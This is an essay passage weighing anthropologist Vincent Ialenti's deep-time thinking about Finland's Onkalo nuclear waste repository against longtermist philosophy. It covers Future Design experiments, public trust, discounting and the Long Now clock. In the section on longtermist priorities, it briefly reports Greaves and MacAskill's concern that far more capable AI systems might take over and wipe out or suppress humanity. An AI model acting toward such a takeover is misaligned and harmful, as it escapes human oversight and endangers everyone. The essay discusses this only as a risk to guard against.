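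Ialenti's own findings make this problem worse. At the roundtable he said that the level of detail in a safety assessment often depended on how much time and money its authors had. If so, the experts' long view came largely from budgets, deadlines and a division of labour, which an organisation provides. This strengthens his case for supporting experts, but it makes it harder to argue that individuals can acquire the same skill by contemplating for a few minutes a day.

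Ialenti's best reply is that he never promised accurate forecasts. In the radio interview he says there is nothing arcane about analogy, and he quotes a line from his book: "Accept futility; reckon deep time anyway." The purpose of deep-time thinking is to get some distance from the present and feel empathy for people who don't exist yet. That is a reasonable aim, but the claim that the practice achieves it is a psychological one that somebody could test.

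Ialenti doesn't seem to have tested the exercises. He reports no trial of them in his articles and interviews, and reviewers who describe the book in detail mention none. To support daily practice, he cites corporate coaches who recommend breaks from familiar patterns of thought and cognitive scientists who study creativity, but neither provides evidence on whether the exercises change people's decisions about the future. Mummah tried one exercise and describes it in Edge Effects. She learned that the New Mexico plateau where she was living is made of volcanic ash less than two million years old. She had rarely thought about the place's future before, and now she wondered about another eruption and what would leak from the local landfill. She doesn't report doing anything differently as a result.

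The closest experimental evidence comes from Japan, where a movement called Future Design asks people to speak for future generations. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) had students at Kochi University of Technology play a game in groups of three. Each group had up to ten minutes to choose between two sums, starting at 3,600 and 2,700 yen, and to agree how to split the money. Taking the larger sum reduced both options by 900 yen for the next group in the chain, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged. If every group took the larger sum, the fifth group would get nothing.

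In some chains, the experimenters told one of the three members to negotiate on behalf of the groups still to come, though that member's pay still depended on what the current group chose. Of the groups with a representative, 60 percent (21 of 35) took the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 28 percent (7 of 25) of those without one. About 54 percent of the representatives' fellow members also ended up favouring the sustainable option, against 28 percent of people in the groups without a representative.

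The 60 groups weren't independent, because later groups in each chain could see earlier groups' choices on a whiteboard. But the pattern was the same among the first groups, which had nobody to copy. Five of the seven with a representative chose the sustainable option, compared with one of the five without. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that copying doesn't explain the whole effect. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have tried to do what their professors seemed to want, and that participants could see the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room.

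Later results are mixed. Tatsuyoshi Saijo, who founded the approach and helped run the experiment, reports in *Future design* (2025) that a representative made no difference in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where about 30 percent of groups chose the sustainable option either way. The researchers then changed the procedure. Everyone first imagined being the next generation and said what it would want from the present one, then returned to their own role and chose again. The share choosing the sustainable option rose above 80 percent. Outside the laboratory, residents of the Japanese town of Yahaba took part in Future Design sessions and proposed higher water rates, which the town later adopted. Without a comparison group, nobody can say what the residents would have proposed otherwise. Saijo says the long-term effects still need study.

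Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, tested something closer to one of Ialenti's solitary exercises. In an online survey of 950 people in Taiwan, they asked a random half to imagine travelling to 2050 in a time machine and write down what they found. They then asked this half to imagine returning as representatives of future generations and compare carbon-tax plans with a plan without the tax. This half was 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the other half to choose the tax. But the tax was hypothetical, and everybody got the same small voucher whatever they chose. Kuo and colleagues also cite a study in which a similar exercise didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

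These studies give Ialenti some support. Imagining future people can shift choices, at least for a short time, when participants have a decision to make and a definite role to play. A person contemplating the year 12,020 on a walk has neither, and participants in the experiments thought ahead only to the next group of students or a few decades. A fair test would randomly assign some town councils to do a deep-time exercise just before voting on something like a landfill or a sea wall, then compare their votes with those of other councils.

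### Trust and power

Solomon thinks Finland's success is probably due much more to public trust in government and other institutions than to Posiva's long-term planning. If so, another country could learn everything in Ialenti's book and still fail to open a repository.

Ialenti acknowledges in an interview that public acceptance of Onkalo can't be separated from Finland's general trust in expertise, but he argues that the nuclear experts earned some of that trust. Around 2000 they held hearings near Olkiluoto and studied residents' technical worries, even those that scientists had dismissed. The municipality also had the right to refuse the repository. He contrasts this with Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government chose the site first and defended the choice afterwards.

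It's a good reply, though it credits a local veto, which is ordinary politics and doesn't require anyone to think about the next ice age. Ialenti's later work at the Department of Energy fits this too. He managed a consortium of 12 teams that worked on involving communities in decisions about nuclear waste. Solomon's objection doesn't address safety, however. Trust can get a repository built, but it doesn't slow corrosion, and accurate calculations matter even more in a country that trusts its experts.

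Silvast thinks Ialenti divides the Finnish public too neatly into people who trust experts and people who oppose them. Research on people living near Onkalo has found a mixture of trust and distrust, along with views about moral responsibility, risks and benefits. Ialenti's material is sometimes subtler than his framing, and Silvast points to Ialenti's remark that most Finns he met saw the repository as a "pragmatic solution to an unfortunate problem". In the interview, Ialenti also argues against trusting science too much, citing the hundreds of nuclear tests in Nevada that spread fallout across the United States.

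Once Ialenti grants that some distrust of experts is justified, though, the "deflation of expertise" becomes a less useful diagnosis, because it doesn't help anyone decide which experts to believe. Experts disagreed about copper corrosion, so telling citizens to respect expertise would not have helped them choose a side.

Hietala's *Safer-than* (2021) is less admiring of Posiva's methods. She argues that the company uses historical and cultural evidence and "discursive tactics" to support its scientific case and make nuclear waste disposal seem more familiar. On this account, a Roman nail is partly a means of persuasion. The two accounts are compatible, since an analogy can both inform and reassure, but a citizen who learns from Posiva's analogies should also learn to notice when one reassures more than it informs. Ialenti's advice to look for where an analogy fails is useful here.

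The most political criticism comes from a fellow anthropologist, who enjoyed the book but found it odd that Ialenti didn't discuss capitalism or racism. The critic argues that people think short-term because markets reward them for it, that market values have helped to devalue expertise, and that environmental harm falls hardest on racialised communities. The critic also asks who benefits when experts lead everybody's thinking about the future, if most recognised experts are white and privileged, and worries that talk of distant millennia may draw attention away from people who are suffering now.

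Ialenti has partial answers. He notes that Yucca Mountain lies close to Indigenous communities, in a state with few electoral votes. In the *Scientific American* essay, he describes how the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation will carry out its own assessment of the Canadian repository alongside the federal one. He also raises the possibility of legal duties for polluting industries. But he doesn't explain how such laws would pass despite opposition from the companies that profit without them. His exercises mostly train people to imagine the future and give them little practice in that kind of politics.

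## How does Ialenti's outlook compare with longtermism?

Ialenti calls long-range thinking "long-termism", which is spelled almost the same as "longtermism", a view in moral philosophy. According to Steele's *Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill coined the unhyphenated term in 2017 for the idea that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". It caught on among effective altruists, who try to work out, using evidence and reason, how individuals can best help the world.

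In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill reduces the argument for longtermism to three claims: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. Familiar appeals for long-term thinking, such as those about climate change, usually concern the coming decades or perhaps the next century. Longtermists also consider effects thousands or even millions of years away, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad explain in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Posiva's experts are among the few other people who plan on that scale.

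### What longtermists want to do first

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a stricter version of longtermism. They claim that in the most important decisions we face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as starting about a century from now, so it includes nearly everything in Posiva's safety case.

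They are concerned with how a society or a donor should spend money when any cause is allowed, and which career a person should choose. They think it possible, "but far from obvious", that the far future also matters most in government decisions within a narrow field. Choosing where to put nuclear waste is one such decision, so strong longtermism doesn't determine what Finland should do with its fuel. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise distinguish the minimal view that the standard arguments support from a more expansive one, and leave open which is more plausible.

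Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of how many people are still to come assumes that humanity lasts a million years, which is within the usual range for a mammal species, with ten billion lives in each century:

10⁴ centuries × 10¹⁰ lives per century = 10¹⁴ lives

Their main estimate, 10²⁴, is an expected number, meaning an average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. It allows for some chance that people settle other planets or that computers become conscious.

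Their examples of risks to work on are asteroids, pandemics (especially from engineered viruses) and artificial intelligence. They say AI systems far more capable than people might take over and wipe out or permanently suppress humanity, or an authoritarian state might use such systems to stay in power for as long as civilisation lasts. They compare work on these risks with malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. The table gives their estimates of the lives, or the equivalent in value, that $100 would save.

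| Use of $100 | If 10¹⁴ lives are to come | If 10²⁴ lives are to come |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 trillion |

On the cautious estimate, only spending on AI safety does more good than spending on bednets, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that nobody has hard data on how much good such spending does. They assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion, spent carefully, would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. They consider both figures conservative, since experts surveyed tended to put the chance at 1 to 10 percent. A reader who doubts the AI figures and sets aside space settlement and conscious computers has little reason to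 prefer longtermist causes to bednets.

### Six cancers and a hundred million lives

Nuclear waste stays dangerous for a very long time, yet it isn't among Greaves and MacAskill's priorities. A rough calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows why. Suppose somebody cuts the risk of human extinction by one in a million, with 10¹⁴ future lives at stake:

10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁴ = 10⁸ lives

That is a hundred million expected lives. Now suppose that Onkalo leaks and gives 100 villagers the highest dose Finnish law allows, 0.1 millisievert (0.0001 sievert) a year, for 10,000 years. At a cancer risk of about 5.7 percent per sievert, the result is

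100 people × 0.0001 Sv × 10,000 years × 0.057 per Sv ≈ 6 cancers

The one-in-a-million reduction is an assumption, with no cost attached. If Greaves and MacAskill's estimates scale proportionally, achieving it would cost about $100 million through AI safety but around $550 billion through pandemic preparedness.

The 5.7 percent comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection and includes a small allowance for hereditary harm. The figure for cancer alone is 5.5 percent, which hardly changes the answer. The larger problem is the Commission's assumption that risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses. At 0.1 millisievert a year, far below natural background radiation, no study could detect the effect, and scientists dispute whether the true risk is lower, higher or zero. The Commission advises against predicting deaths by adding up tiny doses over long periods,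 so the estimate of six cancers gives only a sense of scale.

These doubts are too small to close the gap. Even if the villagers received ten times the legal dose for a million years, the same method would give 5,700 cancers, which is less than one ten-thousandth of a hundred million. A fairer comparison would also count the harm Onkalo prevents, because the alternative is to leave the fuel in stores that need looking after indefinitely. That harm could be far greater than six cancers, but it would be unlikely to end humanity.

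Whether something is a longtermist priority depends not just on its time span but also on how much of the future is at stake and whether extra effort would change the outcome. Greaves and MacAskill say that people never think about effects hundreds or thousands of years away, except with nuclear waste and climate change. In Finland, the law already requires a company to work on nuclear waste and a regulator to check the results, so another donation would probably achieve little.

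### A village, a microbe and the sum of all lives

Finnish law limits the dose to the small community near the site, however few people live there, so Posiva couldn't use the calculation above to excuse exceeding it. If 100 villagers received a millisievert a year, Onkalo would fail the legal test, even though the harm would barely change a sum over all future lives. Greaves and MacAskill start by adding up everyone's welfare, although they argue that their conclusion also holds under several other moral theories.

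Ialenti's concern extends beyond people. In *The Art of Pondering Distant Future Earths*, he describes a microbe floating in a northern lake in 35,012 CE. The lake is what remains of the Baltic Sea, Denmark and Sweden have become one landmass, the last human has died, and the land is still rising. The safety of the lake's water, he writes, still "hinges on the work of a handful of human safety case experts".

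Most longtermists would consider human extinction, which happens before Ialenti's scene begins, the worst event in the story. Greaves and MacAskill think it extremely unlikely that humanity would evolve again, so extinction means the loss of every life that could have followed. A clean lake would make up for little of that loss. The microbe presumably feels nothing and so adds nothing to total welfare, although any fish or birds at the lake might count.

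Ialenti wants readers to develop empathy for "landscapes, people, and other organisms". The scene vividly shows that the waste can outlast everybody who benefited from the electricity, but it doesn't explain why a microbe's water matters morally, or how much. An ecologist who values the lake for its own sake would answer differently from someone who thinks only creatures that can feel matter.

Longtermists also disagree about extinction. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist can't be worse off. Greaves and MacAskill reply that someone who holds this view should still worry about an entrenched AI dictatorship, because a large population would exist with or without the dictatorship, and its members' lives could go well or badly.

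### Worst cases and averages

Posiva's modellers lean towards the worst case, while Greaves and MacAskill calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

The two methods treat unlikely outcomes differently. Finnish rules tolerate an event that would expose people to significant radiation if it is improbable enough. In an expected-value calculation, a very unlikely outcome can still dominate the total if it is large enough. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, even a 0.01 percent chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total, so many that scenarios confined to Earth barely affect it.

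Many people find such conclusions fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. Greaves and MacAskill regard this objection as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They reply that theories that avoid fanaticism have strange implications of their own, and that the odds society faces are often no smaller than those people already act on. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive to reduce a risk of about one in a million, and they estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They admit that this second reply is weaker for a single donor giving $10,000, whose odds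 might be one in ten billion.

Greaves and MacAskill resemble Posiva in choosing figures that count against their own case. Their cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives works much like a pessimistic assumption about groundwater. But Posiva can check its groundwater figures against borehole measurements, and there is no comparable way to check an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### Can anyone foresee effects so far away?

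In *Dreaming in millennia*, the historian Roland Wenzlhuemer objects that longtermists can't connect an act today to its consequences thousands of years later. Greaves and MacAskill discuss several versions of this worry. The simplest is that any act, even a shopping trip, changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, with huge consequences that nobody can predict. They think these unpredictable effects cancel out when we compare two options, because we have no reason to expect them to favour either one.

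Another version of the objection is that effects fade over time. Longtermists respond by looking for "persistent states", conditions that last a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example because it is permanent. If an asteroid survey makes extinction slightly less likely, its effect doesn't fade, and we can know that without knowing what people will eat or believe in 12,020 CE.

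Onkalo gives this reply some support. Posiva in effect tries to put the fuel into a persistent state by sealing it in rock where little changes, and the experts could trace what might follow because few causes are involved and most of them act slowly. They also avoided predicting how society will change by assuming that people would go on living much as they do now. Longtermists who work on asteroids can avoid such predictions too, as long as they assume that future lives will on average be worth living, but those who worry about an AI dictatorship have to judge which governments will gain power, how they will use it and whether anyone could remove them.

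The hardest version of the objection is that considerations nobody has thought of could change which actions are best. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force because they didn't know that science would matter more. They reply that we can allow for unknown possibilities in our estimates and still act reasonably on what we know. They also think it is too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems right, but their case also depends on how much more likely success is. If the chance of AI catastrophe were 0.001 percent and spending $1 billion removed only 0.001 percent of that risk, then with 10¹⁴ lives to come, $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call that combination of figures unreasonable but accept that the point is contentious.

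### How much should the future weigh?

Ialenti mostly avoids these arguments. Solomon complains that the book "largely ignores ethics", apart from a passing reference to the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette's work on nuclear waste. It's a serious gap. Ialenti teaches readers to pay attention to people in the distant future, but a town choosing between a safer landfill and a new clinic also needs to know how much those people's interests should count.

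Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give a clear answer, that the moral importance of what happens doesn't depend on when it happens. The alternative is to count future lives for less simply because they come later, and over deep time even a small discount has enormous effects. At 0.1 percent a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for

1 ÷ 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/22,000

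of a life today. Somebody who accepted that rate could largely ignore the farmer of 12,020 CE. Greaves and MacAskill say their own argument would fail with even a modest discount of this kind.

Finnish law limits later radiation exposure to what people accept at the time of burial, so a villager thousands of years from now gets the protection that people today would want. Ialenti could have used this rule as the starting point for an ethics, since it treats later people's health as seriously as ours without requiring anyone to estimate how many of them there will be. But it sets only a minimum and gives no guidance on how much more a society should spend once it has met the limit.

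Ialenti's more recent writing has a stronger ethical tone. The title of his 2026 essay on Yucca Mountain, *What America Owes The Nuclear Future*, refers to a debt, and Noema's author page, *Vincent Ialenti*, introduces the essay with a line about "civilization's longest promise". A debt or a promise would be a different foundation from longtermism's, because the obligation comes from something people did. On that basis, the generation that used the electricity would owe a safe place for the waste, however many people live afterwards.

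Longtermists' clear answer raises harder questions about sacrifice. In *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, a review of Adam Becker's book on Silicon Valley futurism, Tushnet (2026) says that some of these futurists' reasoning leads them to endorse deaths now for the sake of trillions of people later. Greaves and MacAskill reject such trades. They say their argument wouldn't have justified the guillotine even if the French Revolution had good long-term effects, partly because France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. But they think people in rich countries, and society as a whole, should do much more for the far future than they do now.

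The two outlooks therefore lead to different kinds of action. Ialenti wants schools and workplaces to make people better at imagining distant times. Greaves and MacAskill want donors to compare charities and graduates to consider choosing AI safety research over development economics. They also suggest that society could save money in a fund for later use, and cite a Texas school fund that has lasted since 1854.

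From that perspective, *Deep Time Reckoning* can seem vague. One reader, summarizing the book on a forum for effective altruists, called its suggestions "somewhat nebulous" and warned that it wasn't a book of concrete proposals for tackling existential problems, meaning threats of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's prospects. Another replied that the book had felt "incomplete" but hoped for more books like it, with more exercises and guidance.

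Longtermists are weaker at reaching the public. Another essay titled *Longtermism*, a response to the academic literature, argues that if the case for protecting future generations needs this much philosophy, public debate will never be able to follow it. Few people need a better theory of tiny probabilities to decide whether to care about their descendants. Stories such as the farmer's or the microbe's might reach some of them, though people can't use a story to work out which risk to reduce first.

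### From "long-termism" to *Longstorming*

Ialenti has long used "long-termist" approvingly. A 2017 introduction to his article *When Deep Time Becomes Shallow* asks whether the Finnish experts' "radical long-termism" could help in the present environmental crisis. In his 2020 book, he uses the word for a habit that anyone can learn, without a commitment to adding up future lives.

In his 2022 essay *Keeping Time Into The Great Beyond*, Ialenti is more ambivalent about the Long Now Foundation, another group of long-range thinkers, which came out of Silicon Valley's 1990s boom. He joined the group on a catered "trip of self-reliance" to the Nevada desert. The foundation is known for a giant clock meant to keep time for 10,000 years. The inventor Danny Hillis conceived it in 1986, hoping it would counter his colleagues' obsession with faster computers. Jeff Bezos later gave $42 million, and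 the clock's site moved to Texas, near his spaceport.

Critics have called the clock a distraction for the ultra-rich, and Ialenti partly agrees. He asks why anyone would pay for a monument instead of long-term climate work, and points out that the technology industry profits from the short-term thinking it claims to oppose. He also traces links between people around the foundation and oil companies, intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. But he says the trip never bored him, and he thinks tearing the clock down would be as silly as revering it. He warns against "tempocentrism", the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Robert Textor's word for being too wrapped up in one's own time.

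Ialenti also defends the clock by noting that *The Smurfs 2* had a budget of $105 million. An effective altruist would probably compare the clock's $42 million cost with spending on bednets, which could save roughly 10,000 people for the same amount at Greaves and MacAskill's figure of about $4,000 a life. Ialenti's patience with many interpretations makes him a good observer of the clock's admirers and critics, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to build it.

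The Long Now Foundation is separate from the longtermism movement, which the essay doesn't discuss. Ialenti's next book, *Longstorming: Beyond the Age of Haste*, may address the movement more directly. MIT Press plans to publish it around 5 January 2027. According to Penguin Random House, the book is about an ethos of patience that "resists the techno-solutionism of the 'longtermism' movement", and it invites readers "not to control the future but to imagine it otherwise". The clock is one of its case studies.

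That is a publisher's description, and Ialenti doesn't seem to have criticised the movement elsewhere in his own words. His biography on Long Now Boston's *Vincent Ialenti* page describes the same project as a study of how combining ideas about past and future changes the way people think and live, and doesn't mention longtermism.

"Solutionism" is the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for the belief that technology is always the answer. Tushnet accuses Silicon Valley of it and argues that our main problems are social. Other critics make related charges against longtermism itself. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* agrees with the complaint that the movement indulges its donors' "techno-utopian fantasies", but calls it incomplete. Kemper (2024), in *Deep Time and Microtime*, argues that Silicon Valley funds longtermism because talk of distant ages distracts from present injustice. A fellow anthropologist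 raised much the same worry about Ialenti's book, so Ialenti can't direct it only at longtermists.

No longtermist seems to have answered the new book yet, but the likely reply is that much of the movement's work aims to restrain particular technologies. Greaves and MacAskill's proposals include stronger healthcare systems and cooperation between countries on AI. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* says that longtermists disagree about technological development and don't have to favour expansion into space. A longtermist could also point out that the copper canister in a bed of clay, which Ialenti admires, is a technological solution.

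This reply answers the claim that longtermists trust technology to solve everything. It is weaker against the complaint about utopian fantasies, because the largest estimates of future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's case come from space settlement and conscious computers.
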